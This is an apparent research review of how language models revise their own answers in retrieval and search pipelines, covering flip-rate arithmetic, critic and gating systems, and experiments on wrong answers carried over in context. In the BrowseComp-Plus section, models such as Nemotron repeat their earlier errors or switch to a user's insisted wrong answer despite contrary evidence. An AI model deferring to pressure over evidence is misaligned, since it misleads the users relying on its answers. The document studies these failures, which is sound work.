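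In the bad Voss run, a careful critique of the draft answer "1891" could show that no passage gives the painter's birthplace. But without another search, the model still lacks her birthplace, Halmer, so it can only keep the answer, withdraw it or guess. Critique without new evidence is more useful when the passages contain the answer but the model has misread them.

Most measurements concern critique without new evidence, and many come from tasks that involve no retrieval at all.

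### The arithmetic of one revision

A helpful flip turns a wrong answer correct, and a harmful flip turns a correct answer wrong. The correction rate *R* is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes correct. The harm rate *H* is the share of initially correct answers that it makes wrong. If the initial accuracy is *A*, helpful flips occur on (1 − *A*)*R* of all questions and harmful flips on *AH*, so

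change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*.

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, with a correction rate of 30% and a harm rate of 10%. Revision repairs six of the 20 wrong answers but spoils eight of the 80 correct ones. Accuracy falls to 78%, even though the model is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. Failures rise from 20 to 22, an amplification ratio of 1.1.

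Revision raises accuracy only if the ratio of the correction rate to the harm rate, *R*/*H*, is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*), where *A* is the accuracy of the first answers. At 50% accuracy, the correction rate just has to exceed the harm rate. At 80% it has to be more than four times as high, and at 95% more than 19 times.

### Repeated revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend this calculation to many rounds. If the two rates stay the same, accuracy after round *t* is

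*A*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁(1 − *H*) + (1 − *A*ₜ₋₁)*R*.

Accuracy stops changing when harmful and helpful flips balance, which happens at

limit = *R*/(*R* + *H*).

In the example, the limit is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − *R* − *H*, here 0.6, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, 76.8% and 76.1% in the first three rounds. Even at the limit, 7.5 of every 100 answers turn wrong in each round and another 7.5 turn correct.

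Repeated revision therefore lowers the accuracy of a system that starts above its limit and raises the accuracy of one that starts below it. With the same rates, a system that starts at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%. The system that starts at 80% can lose at most five points. The possible loss is larger if the limit is lower, and the limit would be zero if revision never corrected a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, but it is a lower bound for a system that starts above it.

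The theory assumes that the rates are constant and that the model receives only its latest answer in each round. To test it, Yang and colleagues asked models the same question again for five rounds. They estimated the rates from a single revision and used them to predict the remaining rounds. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. The tests covered eight models and eight datasets, including HotpotQA, but not every combination. The models received no new evidence in any round.

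In a more direct test, they artificially set Llama-3-8B's initial accuracy to values between 0% and 100%. Accuracy converged to the same level each time, as the theory predicts. When they asked the model "Are you sure?" about its answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from round to round towards a limit.

Constant rates are a simplification. Wrong answers that survive one revision are probably harder to repair than average, so the correction rate should fall over time. Many systems also keep more than the latest answer. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, left all earlier answers in the context while six models revised for up to five rounds, again without new evidence. When the models wrote their own answers, accuracy rose quickly in the first one or two rounds, then often levelled off or declined. Corrections were common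 early on, and changes from right to wrong became more common later. When the models chose from a list of options, they changed few answers.

The theory predicts part of this pattern. As more answers become correct, there are fewer to repair and more to spoil. In the example that starts at 60%, the first revision repairs 12 answers and spoils six, and both numbers then move towards 7.5. But constant rates of repair and spoiling cannot make accuracy rise steadily for several rounds and then fall, so either the rates changed or the old answers in the context also affected the revisions.

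### From overall accuracy to flips

Early work reported large gains from self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these gains depended on experimenters using the reference answers to stop revision once an answer was correct. On 100 HotpotQA questions that GPT-4 answered from memory, this procedure raised accuracy from 49% to 59%. When GPT-4 decided for itself whether to change its answer, accuracy stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after two.

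The formula explains the difference because stopping at a correct answer sets the harm rate to zero, which raises the accuracy limit to 100%. With a correction rate of 30%, a system that starts at 80% accuracy would reach 86%, 90.2% and 93.1% in three rounds. Deployed systems don't have the reference answers, so these gains show what a perfect critic could achieve.

The largest loss was on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one revision and recovered only to 41.8% after the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look plausible and that asking for a critique pushes the model to choose a different one. These results are for models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical value. They showed why a study of revision has to count the correct answers that become wrong.

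Zhang (2026) tested how 29 open-weight models revise their answers after self-critique, with one revision each and no new evidence (*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*). The tests were BoolQ (3,270 yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage), GSM8K (1,319 problems) and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions about whether statements of correlation support a causal claim). BoolQ is the closest to the last step of a retrieval pipeline, because the model answers from a text.

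Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of the 28 on GSM8K and 9 of the 26 on Corr2Cause. Many of the losses were small, and 12 of the 20 on BoolQ were under one percentage point, but Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on that task. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model either reversed most of its answers or gave many that the scoring program could not read.

Zhang gives full flip counts for six settings. The table shows five of them, with the limit calculated from the two rates.

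| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Correction rate | Harm rate | Change in points | Limit at constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
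| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, although revision overturned 19.1% of its correct answers (44 of 230). On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share of its wrong answers and overturned a much smaller share of its correct ones, yet it lost accuracy. The results differ because the 8B model started with 17.4% of its answers correct and the 70B model started with 89.3%. If the 8B model had started at 80% and corrected and overturned answers at the same rates, it would have lost about eight points.

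#### Doubts about the largest gains

A score of 17.4% on GSM8K is surprisingly low, given that Huang and colleagues measured 62.0% for the older Llama-2-70B on a sample of 200 of these problems. Something in the new set-up, such as the prompt, a limit on response length or the way the program extracts answers, may have lowered the score on the first attempt, in which case revision partly compensated for that problem.

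Earlier work had reported that self-correction raised scores from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task that required text containing a list of given words. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

On Corr2Cause, three of the models Zhang tested had an initial accuracy of exactly 84.77%, which suggests that they gave the same answer to nearly every question. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 27.6 points after revision, the most of any model on this task, but its final accuracy of 83.7% was still below theirs. The gain may reflect a shift towards the more common answer rather than better causal reasoning.

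Zhang also warns that the records behind the figures are incomplete. Matched records of individual questions survive for only two GSM8K settings, and the reported accuracy matches them in both. The settings did not all use the same prompts, length limits or rules for reading answers. In a separate summary, Llama-3.1-70B falls from about 35.5% to 8.3% on GSM8K, but in the main results it rises from 35.5% to 36.1%, and the two runs can't be linked closely enough to explain the difference. The count of 20 out of 28 is therefore reasonable evidence that revision often fails to help on BoolQ, but the size of the change for any one model is much less certain.

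### The wording of the critique

Zhang tested the effect of the instruction by giving 11 models the same initial answers to BoolQ questions with five different requests for revision. A neutral version told the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two versions encouraged the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other, and two encouraged it to switch.

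Average accuracy fell with all five versions of the instruction, and it fell least with the neutral one. Stronger requests to switch produced more helpful flips but even more harmful ones. The comparison has no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the milder versions may not be reliable. The result does show that the harm rate depends on both the model and the instruction.

Huang and colleagues also found that self-critique lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K, from 62.0% to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0% after one round, depending on the prompt. The smallest drop came from asking the model to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. The largest came from asking it to report any serious problems, although that prompt also said that the answer might be correct.

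The rule for accepting a revision matters too. In some of Zhang's GSM8K runs, the model had to write either KEEP or CHANGE, and the program kept the old answer unless it found a valid change. Olmo-3-7B got the same 533 problems right before and after revision. In 432 cases, the program kept the answer by default because the model had not given a clear verdict.

This default can prevent a large drop in measured accuracy. In a similar run with Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy was 37.1% with the default but 0.0% when the model's new answers were scored directly, largely because the model did not write them in the expected form. A developer who measured only the new answers would blame the model's reasoning for what was mostly a formatting problem.

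### Gates that choose when to revise

Revision can correct wrong answers but also spoil right ones, so a system could try to revise only where it is likely to help. A gate is a small classifier that makes this choice. Zhang's gates made it before any revision, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence, the length of the response and whether the answer had the right format. Zhang trained them on questions with known answers to learn which features went with revisions that corrected an answer and which went with revisions that spoiled one.

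A useful gate has to beat both always keeping the first answer and always revising it. Comparing the gate only with the first answer would credit it with gains that always revising would have produced anyway.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
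| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned a harmful revision step into a useful one, letting through 276 helpful flips and 106 harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the gain came from revision itself. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate blocked the whole improvement.

Gates beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 settings on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The median gain over the first answer was half a point or less on each task. One reason for the weak results is that a gate has to predict both whether the first answer is wrong and whether revision would correct it. Revising an uncertain answer achieves nothing if the new answer is also wrong.

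Zhang also used a selector to choose one of the three policies for each setting. In 10 of the 82 settings, the chosen policy was less accurate than the first answers. Zhang describes the gate and selector results as exploratory because the surviving files are not enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions it had not been trained on. If some were not, the true gains would be smaller than reported.

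### When external feedback helps

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, concludes that feedback is the main limit on self-correction. Models can usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback, but they are poor at finding their own errors. The survey found no major work in which a model's own prompted feedback improved its best first answers on general tasks.

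It identifies several conditions under which correction does work:

- **A reliable external check exists.** A program that runs generated code can report that it fails.
- **The draft makes new information available.** A system can turn the claims in a draft into search queries that it could not have written beforehand.
- **Checking is much easier than answering.** If a question asks for politicians born in New York, a model can verify each name on its list separately.
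- **The critic has had extensive training.** Many of the successful systems learned from more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

A pipeline that searches again after a critique relies mainly on the second condition. The draft answer "1891" depends on the claim that Edda Voss was born in Brenning, and the system can search for evidence of this. The new results are useful feedback only if they bear on the doubtful claim.

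Kamoi and colleagues also criticise comparisons in which only the revision step can search. In RARR, for example, the model writes its first answer from memory and then corrects it using search results. The corrected answer may well be better, but the model could have searched before writing the first one. Measuring the value of the critique alone requires giving the model the same search tools for its first answer.

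Huang and colleagues recommend comparing self-correction with other methods that use the same number of responses. In their test of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a debate between copies of the model reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

### Critique followed by a search

When the pipeline revises only rejected answers, the critic's mistakes limit both flip rates. The harm rate is the share of correct answers that the critic rejects, multiplied by the share of those that revision makes wrong. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects, multiplied by the share of those that revision corrects. A new search can raise the chance of correction, but only for answers the critic has rejected.

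#### PrefRAG

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrefRAG*, present a system that searches a local collection first and turns to the web when the local results are not good enough. After the system drafts an answer, the same language model grades it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Either of the last two grades leads to these steps:

1. The model explains what is wrong and suggests an improvement.
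2. The system searches both the local collection and the web, using the original question as the query.
3. It adds all the results to the context, along with the draft and the critique.
4. The model resumes the normal search process and writes another answer.

The system does this at most once per question and accepts the next answer whatever its grade. In a case like the bad Voss run, searching with the original question keeps the mistaken belief about Brenning out of the query, which still names the painter. But a search for the whole question may miss a page that covers only one hop.

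Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of the grading step by removing it and using the first answer. The table shows exact match scores on 500 questions per dataset, without and with the step.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6% → 38.8% | 34.4% → 35.8% | 12.2% → 12.8% |
| GLM4-9B, trained to choose sources | 42.6% → 45.0% | 41.8% → 45.2% | 18.4% → 20.2% |
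| GLM4-Plus | 53.8% → 55.0% | 62.8% → 65.2% | 27.0% → 27.4% |

The revision step helped in eight of the nine comparisons, but the differences are small, ranging from a net loss of four correct answers to a net gain of 17, out of 500. With samples of this size, most of the differences could be due to chance, though their consistent direction makes some benefit likely.

The comparison gives only net accuracy, not the number of harmful flips. GLM4-Plus's gain of six answers on HotpotQA could come from six helpful flips and no harmful ones, or from 30 helpful and 24 harmful. The test also does not separate the critique from the extra search, because removing the grade removes both. Wu and colleagues addressed this in Reflective RAG by also forcing an extra search regardless of the verdict, and much of the benefit remained.

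#### RAG-Critic

*RAG-Critic* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a separately trained critic with 3 billion parameters, which learned from mistakes that 15 language models had made on nine datasets. The critic returns a verdict and labels for the type of error, such as incomplete information or an off-topic response. If the critic accepts the answer, the system returns it unchanged. Otherwise, a planning model writes a short program that can search again, rewrite or split the question, summarise documents, and generate a new answer. The system runs the program and replaces the old answer with the result.

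Dong and colleagues tested several critics on 950 correct and 950 wrong answers.

| Critic | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Critic (3B) | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.2% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 46.7% | 89.3% |

These differences can determine whether revision helps. Suppose a system starts at 80% accuracy, and revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers it receives but makes half of the correct ones wrong. Accuracy would then fall by about four points with GPT-4o's error rates and rise by about four with the trained critic's.

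The trained critic's test scores may overstate how well it would work in real use. The test answers came from the same nine datasets as the training data, and Dong and colleagues kept only examples whose labels had passed checks by a model and by people. This filtering probably removed many unclear cases, which a critic is most likely to misjudge.

With Llama-3.1-8B generating the answers, the full system scored 40% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 27% for one-pass RAG. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 21%, compared with 18%. Larger models gained less in some cases. For example, Qwen2.5-72B improved only from 28% to 29% on HotpotQA.

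The same tests included Self-Refine, in which Llama-3.1-8B criticised and rewrote its own drafts without a specially trained critic. Its exact match on HotpotQA was 15%, compared with 27% for one-pass RAG, but it scored higher than one-pass RAG on three datasets that call for longer responses. Revision may have lowered exact match by making answers longer, since a correct answer with extra words doesn't count as a match, but the more lenient F1 score on HotpotQA also fell, from 35.2% to 24.7%.

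Dong and colleagues then removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. The table gives F1 scores with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass RAG | 38.3% | 55.3% | 35.2% |
| Full RAG-Critic | 42.0% | 60.1% | 51.2% |
| Without the trained critic | 37.0% | 56.5% | 47.0% |
| Without automatic planning | 39.2% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

On Natural Questions, the version without the trained critic did slightly worse than one-pass RAG, so whether correction is worthwhile there seems to depend on the quality of the verdict. On HotpotQA, that version kept 11.8 points of the full system's 16-point gain. Much of the improvement on multi-hop questions therefore seems to come from the extra searches and rewritten questions, which one-pass RAG does not have.

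The main results give only net scores and do not count how often revision makes a correct answer wrong. The design limits this harm, because revision can spoil only correct answers that the critic rejects. If the critic rejects correct answers no more often in use than it did on the 950 correct test answers, revision can spoil at most 4.2% of correct answers per round.

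## When an earlier wrong answer stays in the context

The calculation for repeated revision assumed that each round starts from only the latest answer, so a successful correction removes the old error. But in the loop most search agents use, as Liu and Zhu define it, the model bases each action on the question and on the reasoning, action and result of every earlier step.

Suppose an agent writes at step 2 that Edda Voss was born in Brenning. The model then reads that sentence again each time it grades a passage, judges the evidence, writes a query or criticises a draft. If a later search finds the biography that names Halmer, the context contains both claims. Rejecting the draft "1891" does not delete it either. PrefRAG, for example, adds the rejected draft and its critique to the context.

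*IterResearch* (2025) describes a loop that keeps less of its history. In each round, it rebuilds the context from the question, a report that the model keeps up to date, and the last action with its result. An early error reaches later decisions only if the model writes it into the report. But if the model does write "born in Brenning" there, the museum page behind that claim may no longer be in the context to check.

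### How earlier replies affect later ones

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own replies affect its later answers. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The five models had no search tools. In 1,924 conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, a net gain of 5.6 percentage points.

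A shorter context does not explain the effect. On a subset of 264 conversations, the average score rose by 6.9 points when the single word replaced the original replies and by 6.8 points when filler of the same length as the replies did. Some of the flips are probably noise, though. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 replacements of a single reply, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Deleting the whole history also does not help every model, since earlier replies can be useful. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without them.

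Carried-over errors seem fairly common in ordinary conversations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had a judge model examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found that 14.3% wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply, such as a false fact or a piece of code. Replacing the earlier replies with filler removed the error in all 96 cases they retested. This was almost bound to happen, since the text containing the error was gone.

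### Replaying a wrong answer alongside evidence

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* separates the effect of an earlier answer from that of missing evidence. Four open-weight models (Qwen3.5-35B, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b) first answered the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus from memory. When a model committed to a wrong answer, the researchers placed that answer in a new conversation with the same model. This produced 1,843 model-question pairs covering 709 questions.

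The wrong answer appeared in one of three wordings. In the hedged version, the model's earlier turn gives it as a best guess. In the confident version, that turn simply states it as the answer. In the insisting version, the user claims to be certain of it and asks the model to confirm it. The researchers combined each wording, and a version with no earlier answer, with four levels of evidence:

- **None.** The model sees only the conversation.
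- **Neutral.** The passages rank highly in a keyword search for the question, but they contain neither the right answer nor the model's wrong one.
- **Partial.** The passages come from documents that annotators marked as evidence, but the right answer does not appear in them.
- **Complete.** The passages come from all the evidence documents and include the right answer.

For the Voss question, partial evidence might be the biography that names Halmer, and complete evidence would add the page on Halmer station. The models gave one response in each of 26,665 conditions, without search tools. The table shows the share of all responses that repeated a confidently worded wrong answer.

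| Model | None | Neutral | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 95.4% | 37.9% | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma | 94.8% | 50.0% | 29.3% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss | 71.6% | 63.0% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| Nemotron | 96.6% | 88.9% | 75.3% | 27.5% |

The models repeated the wrong answer less often with each improvement in the evidence. The high rates without evidence are unsurprising, because the model had already given that answer from memory. Partial evidence is the most typical condition during a multi-hop search. With partial evidence, three of the models repeated the error in 26% to 36% of responses, and Nemotron did so in 75%. The hedged wording roughly halved these rates, which suggests that an agent might do better to record a doubtful conclusion as doubtful.

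#### Abstaining

When the passages lack the answer, a model should usually abstain. With neutral evidence, Gemma abstained in 57.8% of responses, Qwen3.5 in 41.8%, gpt-oss in 31.9% and Nemotron in 0.6%, averaged over all wordings.

A confident earlier answer made some models less likely to abstain. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when it had neutral evidence and no earlier answer. With its own wrong answer in the conversation, it still abstained on 190 of these, but repeated the error on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31. In a search loop, such a change would stop the search too early, when "not enough evidence" was the justified response.

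The insisting user had the opposite effect on gpt-oss, raising its abstentions by 41.3 points when the evidence was neutral. This may be partly because the user asked for confirmation, and a reply that the model cannot confirm the answer counts as an abstention.

#### Losing correct answers

The clearest harm would be for the earlier answer to make a model miss a question it could otherwise answer from the same passages. The next table compares each model's responses with and without the earlier answer, given complete evidence. "Lost" counts the questions the model got right only without the earlier answer, and "gained" counts those it got right only with it.

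| Model | Questions | Confident: lost, gained | Change in accuracy | Insisting user: lost, gained | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 10, 10 | 0.0 points | 19, 9 | −3.5 points |
| Gemma | 542 | 7, 1 | −1.1 points | 14, 1 | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss | 493 | 17, 7 | −2.0 points | 67, 5 | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron | 523 | 102, 18 | −16.1 points | 179, 7 | −32.9 points |

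Qwen3.5's ten losses and ten gains give a rough idea of how many answers change by chance when a model responds only once per condition. Nemotron had far more losses. Its accuracy was 73.2% with no earlier answer, 57.2% with a confident wrong one and 40.3% when the user insisted. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3.5 is only slightly larger. The choice of questions doesn't seem to explain it either. On 122 questions that all four models had got wrong from memory, Nemotron repeated its confident error 25 times, while each of the others did so at most four times.

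Models with the same loss of accuracy can also behave differently. When the user insisted, gpt-oss lost 67 correct answers. It abstained on 34 of these and switched to the user's wrong answer on only 19, whereas Nemotron mostly agreed with the user.

For three of the four models, then, a wrong answer in their own earlier turn did little damage once the right passages were in the context. But the passages may not always have proved the answer, because "complete" means that the answer appears somewhere in them, and some links in the reasoning may still be missing.

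### Searching with the wrong answer in the conversation

The researchers also gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search tools and tested each on 100 questions. A hedged wrong answer in the model's earlier turn raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 but rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. When the researchers reran Qwen3.5 without changing anything, its accuracy moved by four points, so changes of this size may be noise. The repeated wrong answers seem mainly to have replaced other failures, so the error propagated but was not clearly amplified.

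The wrong answer did not noticeably redirect the search either. It appeared in Qwen3.5's queries nine points more often, but the pages from these runs overlapped with those from a run without the wrong answer about as much as pages from two runs without it overlapped with each other.

Agents may hold on more firmly to a candidate they reach during the search. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes this as "premature branch commitment" on the same benchmark. When GPT-5.5 cannot verify a candidate, it drops that candidate and returns to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 keeps sending queries about it. This description is based on reading the agents' runs, and no experiment tested whether removing the candidate would have let the agent succeed.

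#### More results, and a page placed first

If an agent repeats an error because it has not found the right page, better retrieval should help. The researchers increased the number of results per search from five to 20 while keeping the wrong answer in the conversation. The share of gold documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0. The share of runs in which the agent opened a gold page did not rise. The interval allows for a useful gain in accuracy, but the extra documents did not reliably lead to correct answers.

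A smaller experiment, with 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, controlled what the agents received. The researchers ran it with and without the earlier answer in the context. In one version, they placed a gold page at the top of the first search results, with its usual title and preview, but the agents still had to open it.

The models often did not open a page with the decisive evidence. Nemotron opened one in 38% of runs without the earlier answer and 46% with it, and Qwen3.5 did so in 40% and 36%. These rates were higher than in ordinary searching, where they ranged from 8% to 32%, and Qwen3.5's accuracy rose by 22 points (interval 6 to 38). Nemotron's accuracy rose by 10 points, but the interval included zero.

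#### Delivering the passage

In another version, the researchers put the decisive passage in the agent's instructions at the start and let it search freely. A control supplied a neutral passage in the same way. Compared with the neutral passage, the decisive one raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 (interval 35.4 to 66.0) and by 22.4 points for Nemotron (7.7 to 40.0).

Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to finish. In 19 of its 51 runs with the decisive passage, it searched until the 20-round limit and then returned no text, even when asked for a final answer with no tools available. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were right. With the same passages and questions but no search tools, it answered correctly 89% of the time. Having the tools seems to have kept Nemotron from using evidence it already had.

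The earlier wrong answer was not the main cause of these failures. With the decisive passage, Nemotron answered 12 of 26 questions correctly without the earlier answer and 9 with it. Qwen3.5 answered 23 of 25 correctly without it and 21 with it. The scoring was also strict, and accepting answers that Nemotron had put in bold would raise its counts to 14 and 11.

Larger samples show the same gap between finding evidence and using it. For Liu and Zhu's six agents, 36% to 52% of failures came after at least one gold document had appeared in the search results. In some of these failures the agent never opened the page, and in others it misread it. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, nearly always because its context was full, and in many of those runs it had already found a gold document. Even a perfect search would leave some errors. When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the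 gold documents and no search tools, it answered 87.4% of the questions correctly.

### Correcting errors in the model's own output

A model may treat its own error differently from someone else's. The search experiment tested this by placing the same hedged sentence in either the model's turn or the user's. Qwen3.5 repeated the wrong answer seven points more often when it came from the user, and Nemotron seven points less often, so the average difference was zero (interval −6 to 6). The BrowseComp-Plus experiment without search tools cannot isolate the effect of the speaker, because its insisting version changed both the speaker and the wording.

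Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, makes a similar comparison with planted errors and no search, and finds a large difference. The test puts the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own output, which the model then continues. One example is the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The result is a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in the model's output) / *P*(correct | error in the user's message).

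The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without a separate reasoning phase. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own output.

Tsui attributes this blind spot to ordinary instruction data, which contain very few examples of a writer correcting a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason at length showed little or no blind spot.

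The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, so it does not show how many real errors models would correct if the errors were attributed to someone else. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Copying a draft into a new message, as if another person had written it, may therefore help with only a small share of real mistakes.

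Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a similar test. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model planted an error in this text, and the original model continued from there. In one case, the problem gave an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, and the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B identified the conflict and corrected the rate.

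Recovery varied greatly between models. After the planted error, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.4% to 89.3% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96.4% to 43.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 88.0% to 10.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Command R7B. These results are compatible with Tsui's. Silver and colleagues show that models sometimes correct errors in their own output, and Tsui shows that many models would do so more often if the errors came from a user. Both find that reasoning models do much better.

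#### Recognising an error without escaping it

A wrong answer in the context may influence a model even when the model has identified it as wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when the models started fresh. On 132 hard science questions, one failed solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 47.0% to 16.9%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Cheng and colleagues tested only on competition maths, lost at most about six points.

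Even when the prompt stated that the earlier solution was wrong, most models did worse than when they started fresh. In a number puzzle, their new attempts were also closer in structure to the failed one than fresh attempts were. The measured effect is probably larger than average because the sample contains only problems that strong models sometimes get wrong.

Passing on only the latest answer does not avoid this problem. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous attempt, its accuracy gradually fell, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts rose. Filtering the failed solution worked better. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy recovered to 43.7% after it kept only the steps it judged correct and useful.

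#### Which tests resemble a retrieval loop

| Test | Where the error is | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* | A short answer in an earlier turn | Passages from documents |
| Tsui | The model's output or a user's message | Mainly arithmetic and logic |
| Silver and colleagues | The middle of the model's solution | The problem and the arithmetic |
| Cheng and colleagues | One or two full solutions in the prompt | Solving the problem again |

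The model usually has everything it needs to find the error in the maths tests, but often doesn't in a retrieval loop. Nothing in the question contradicts the claim that Voss was born in Brenning, and reasoning alone would not produce Halmer. The BrowseComp-Plus conditions with an assistant's answer and partial evidence are closer to this situation, though they replay a single sentence without the queries and reasoning that led to it. Tsui's test of the model's own output better matches the form of Search-R1, where reasoning, queries and results form one continuous text.

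Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, test how well models decide whether to search again within the loop. They collected 245 cases in which a query had returned clearly irrelevant results, so the right action was to search again. They ran each case with the conversation showing that the model had made the query, and again with the same results presented as outside information. Almost all the models did about 15% to 30% better when the results were presented as outside information.

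Seeing its own query made a model more likely to open a useless page. Part of the difference could come from the format, since a record of one tool call may encourage another. A model that was more willing to search again would also score better on these cases, even if it judged the results no more accurately.

Zhang and colleagues built an agent that checks search results with a grader that doesn't see the agent's history. On the 165 questions of GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, GPT-4o scored 61.8% with this check and 59.4% without it, a difference of four questions. A second check verifies each reasoning step behind the final answer, also outside the full history. Without it, the agent answered eight fewer questions correctly. Both comparisons remove the whole check, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from hiding the history.

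### Treating the earlier answer as a hypothesis

An easier remedy is to tell the model to doubt its earlier answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* tested an instruction to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis. The model had to find the most relevant evidence, decide whether it supported the hypothesis, contradicted it, or left it open, and then answer or abstain. The test paired each of nine questions with either decisive or neutral passages, with and without a hedged wrong answer, and collected two responses per condition. The table shows how the 72 responses in each row changed when the new instruction replaced the standard one.

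| Model | Correct | Repeated the wrong answer | Other wrong answer | Abstained | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 33 → 33 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 30 → 34 | 8 → 5 |
| Nemotron | 31 → 29 | 12 → 10 | 27 → 15 | 2 → 13 | 0 → 5 |
| Nemotron, passages in a system message | 24 → 13 | 4 → 1 | 40 → 32 | 3 → 14 | 1 → 12 |
| Qwen3-4B, passages in a system message | 27 → 32 | 9 → 1 | 3 → 26 | 21 → 13 | 12 → 0 |

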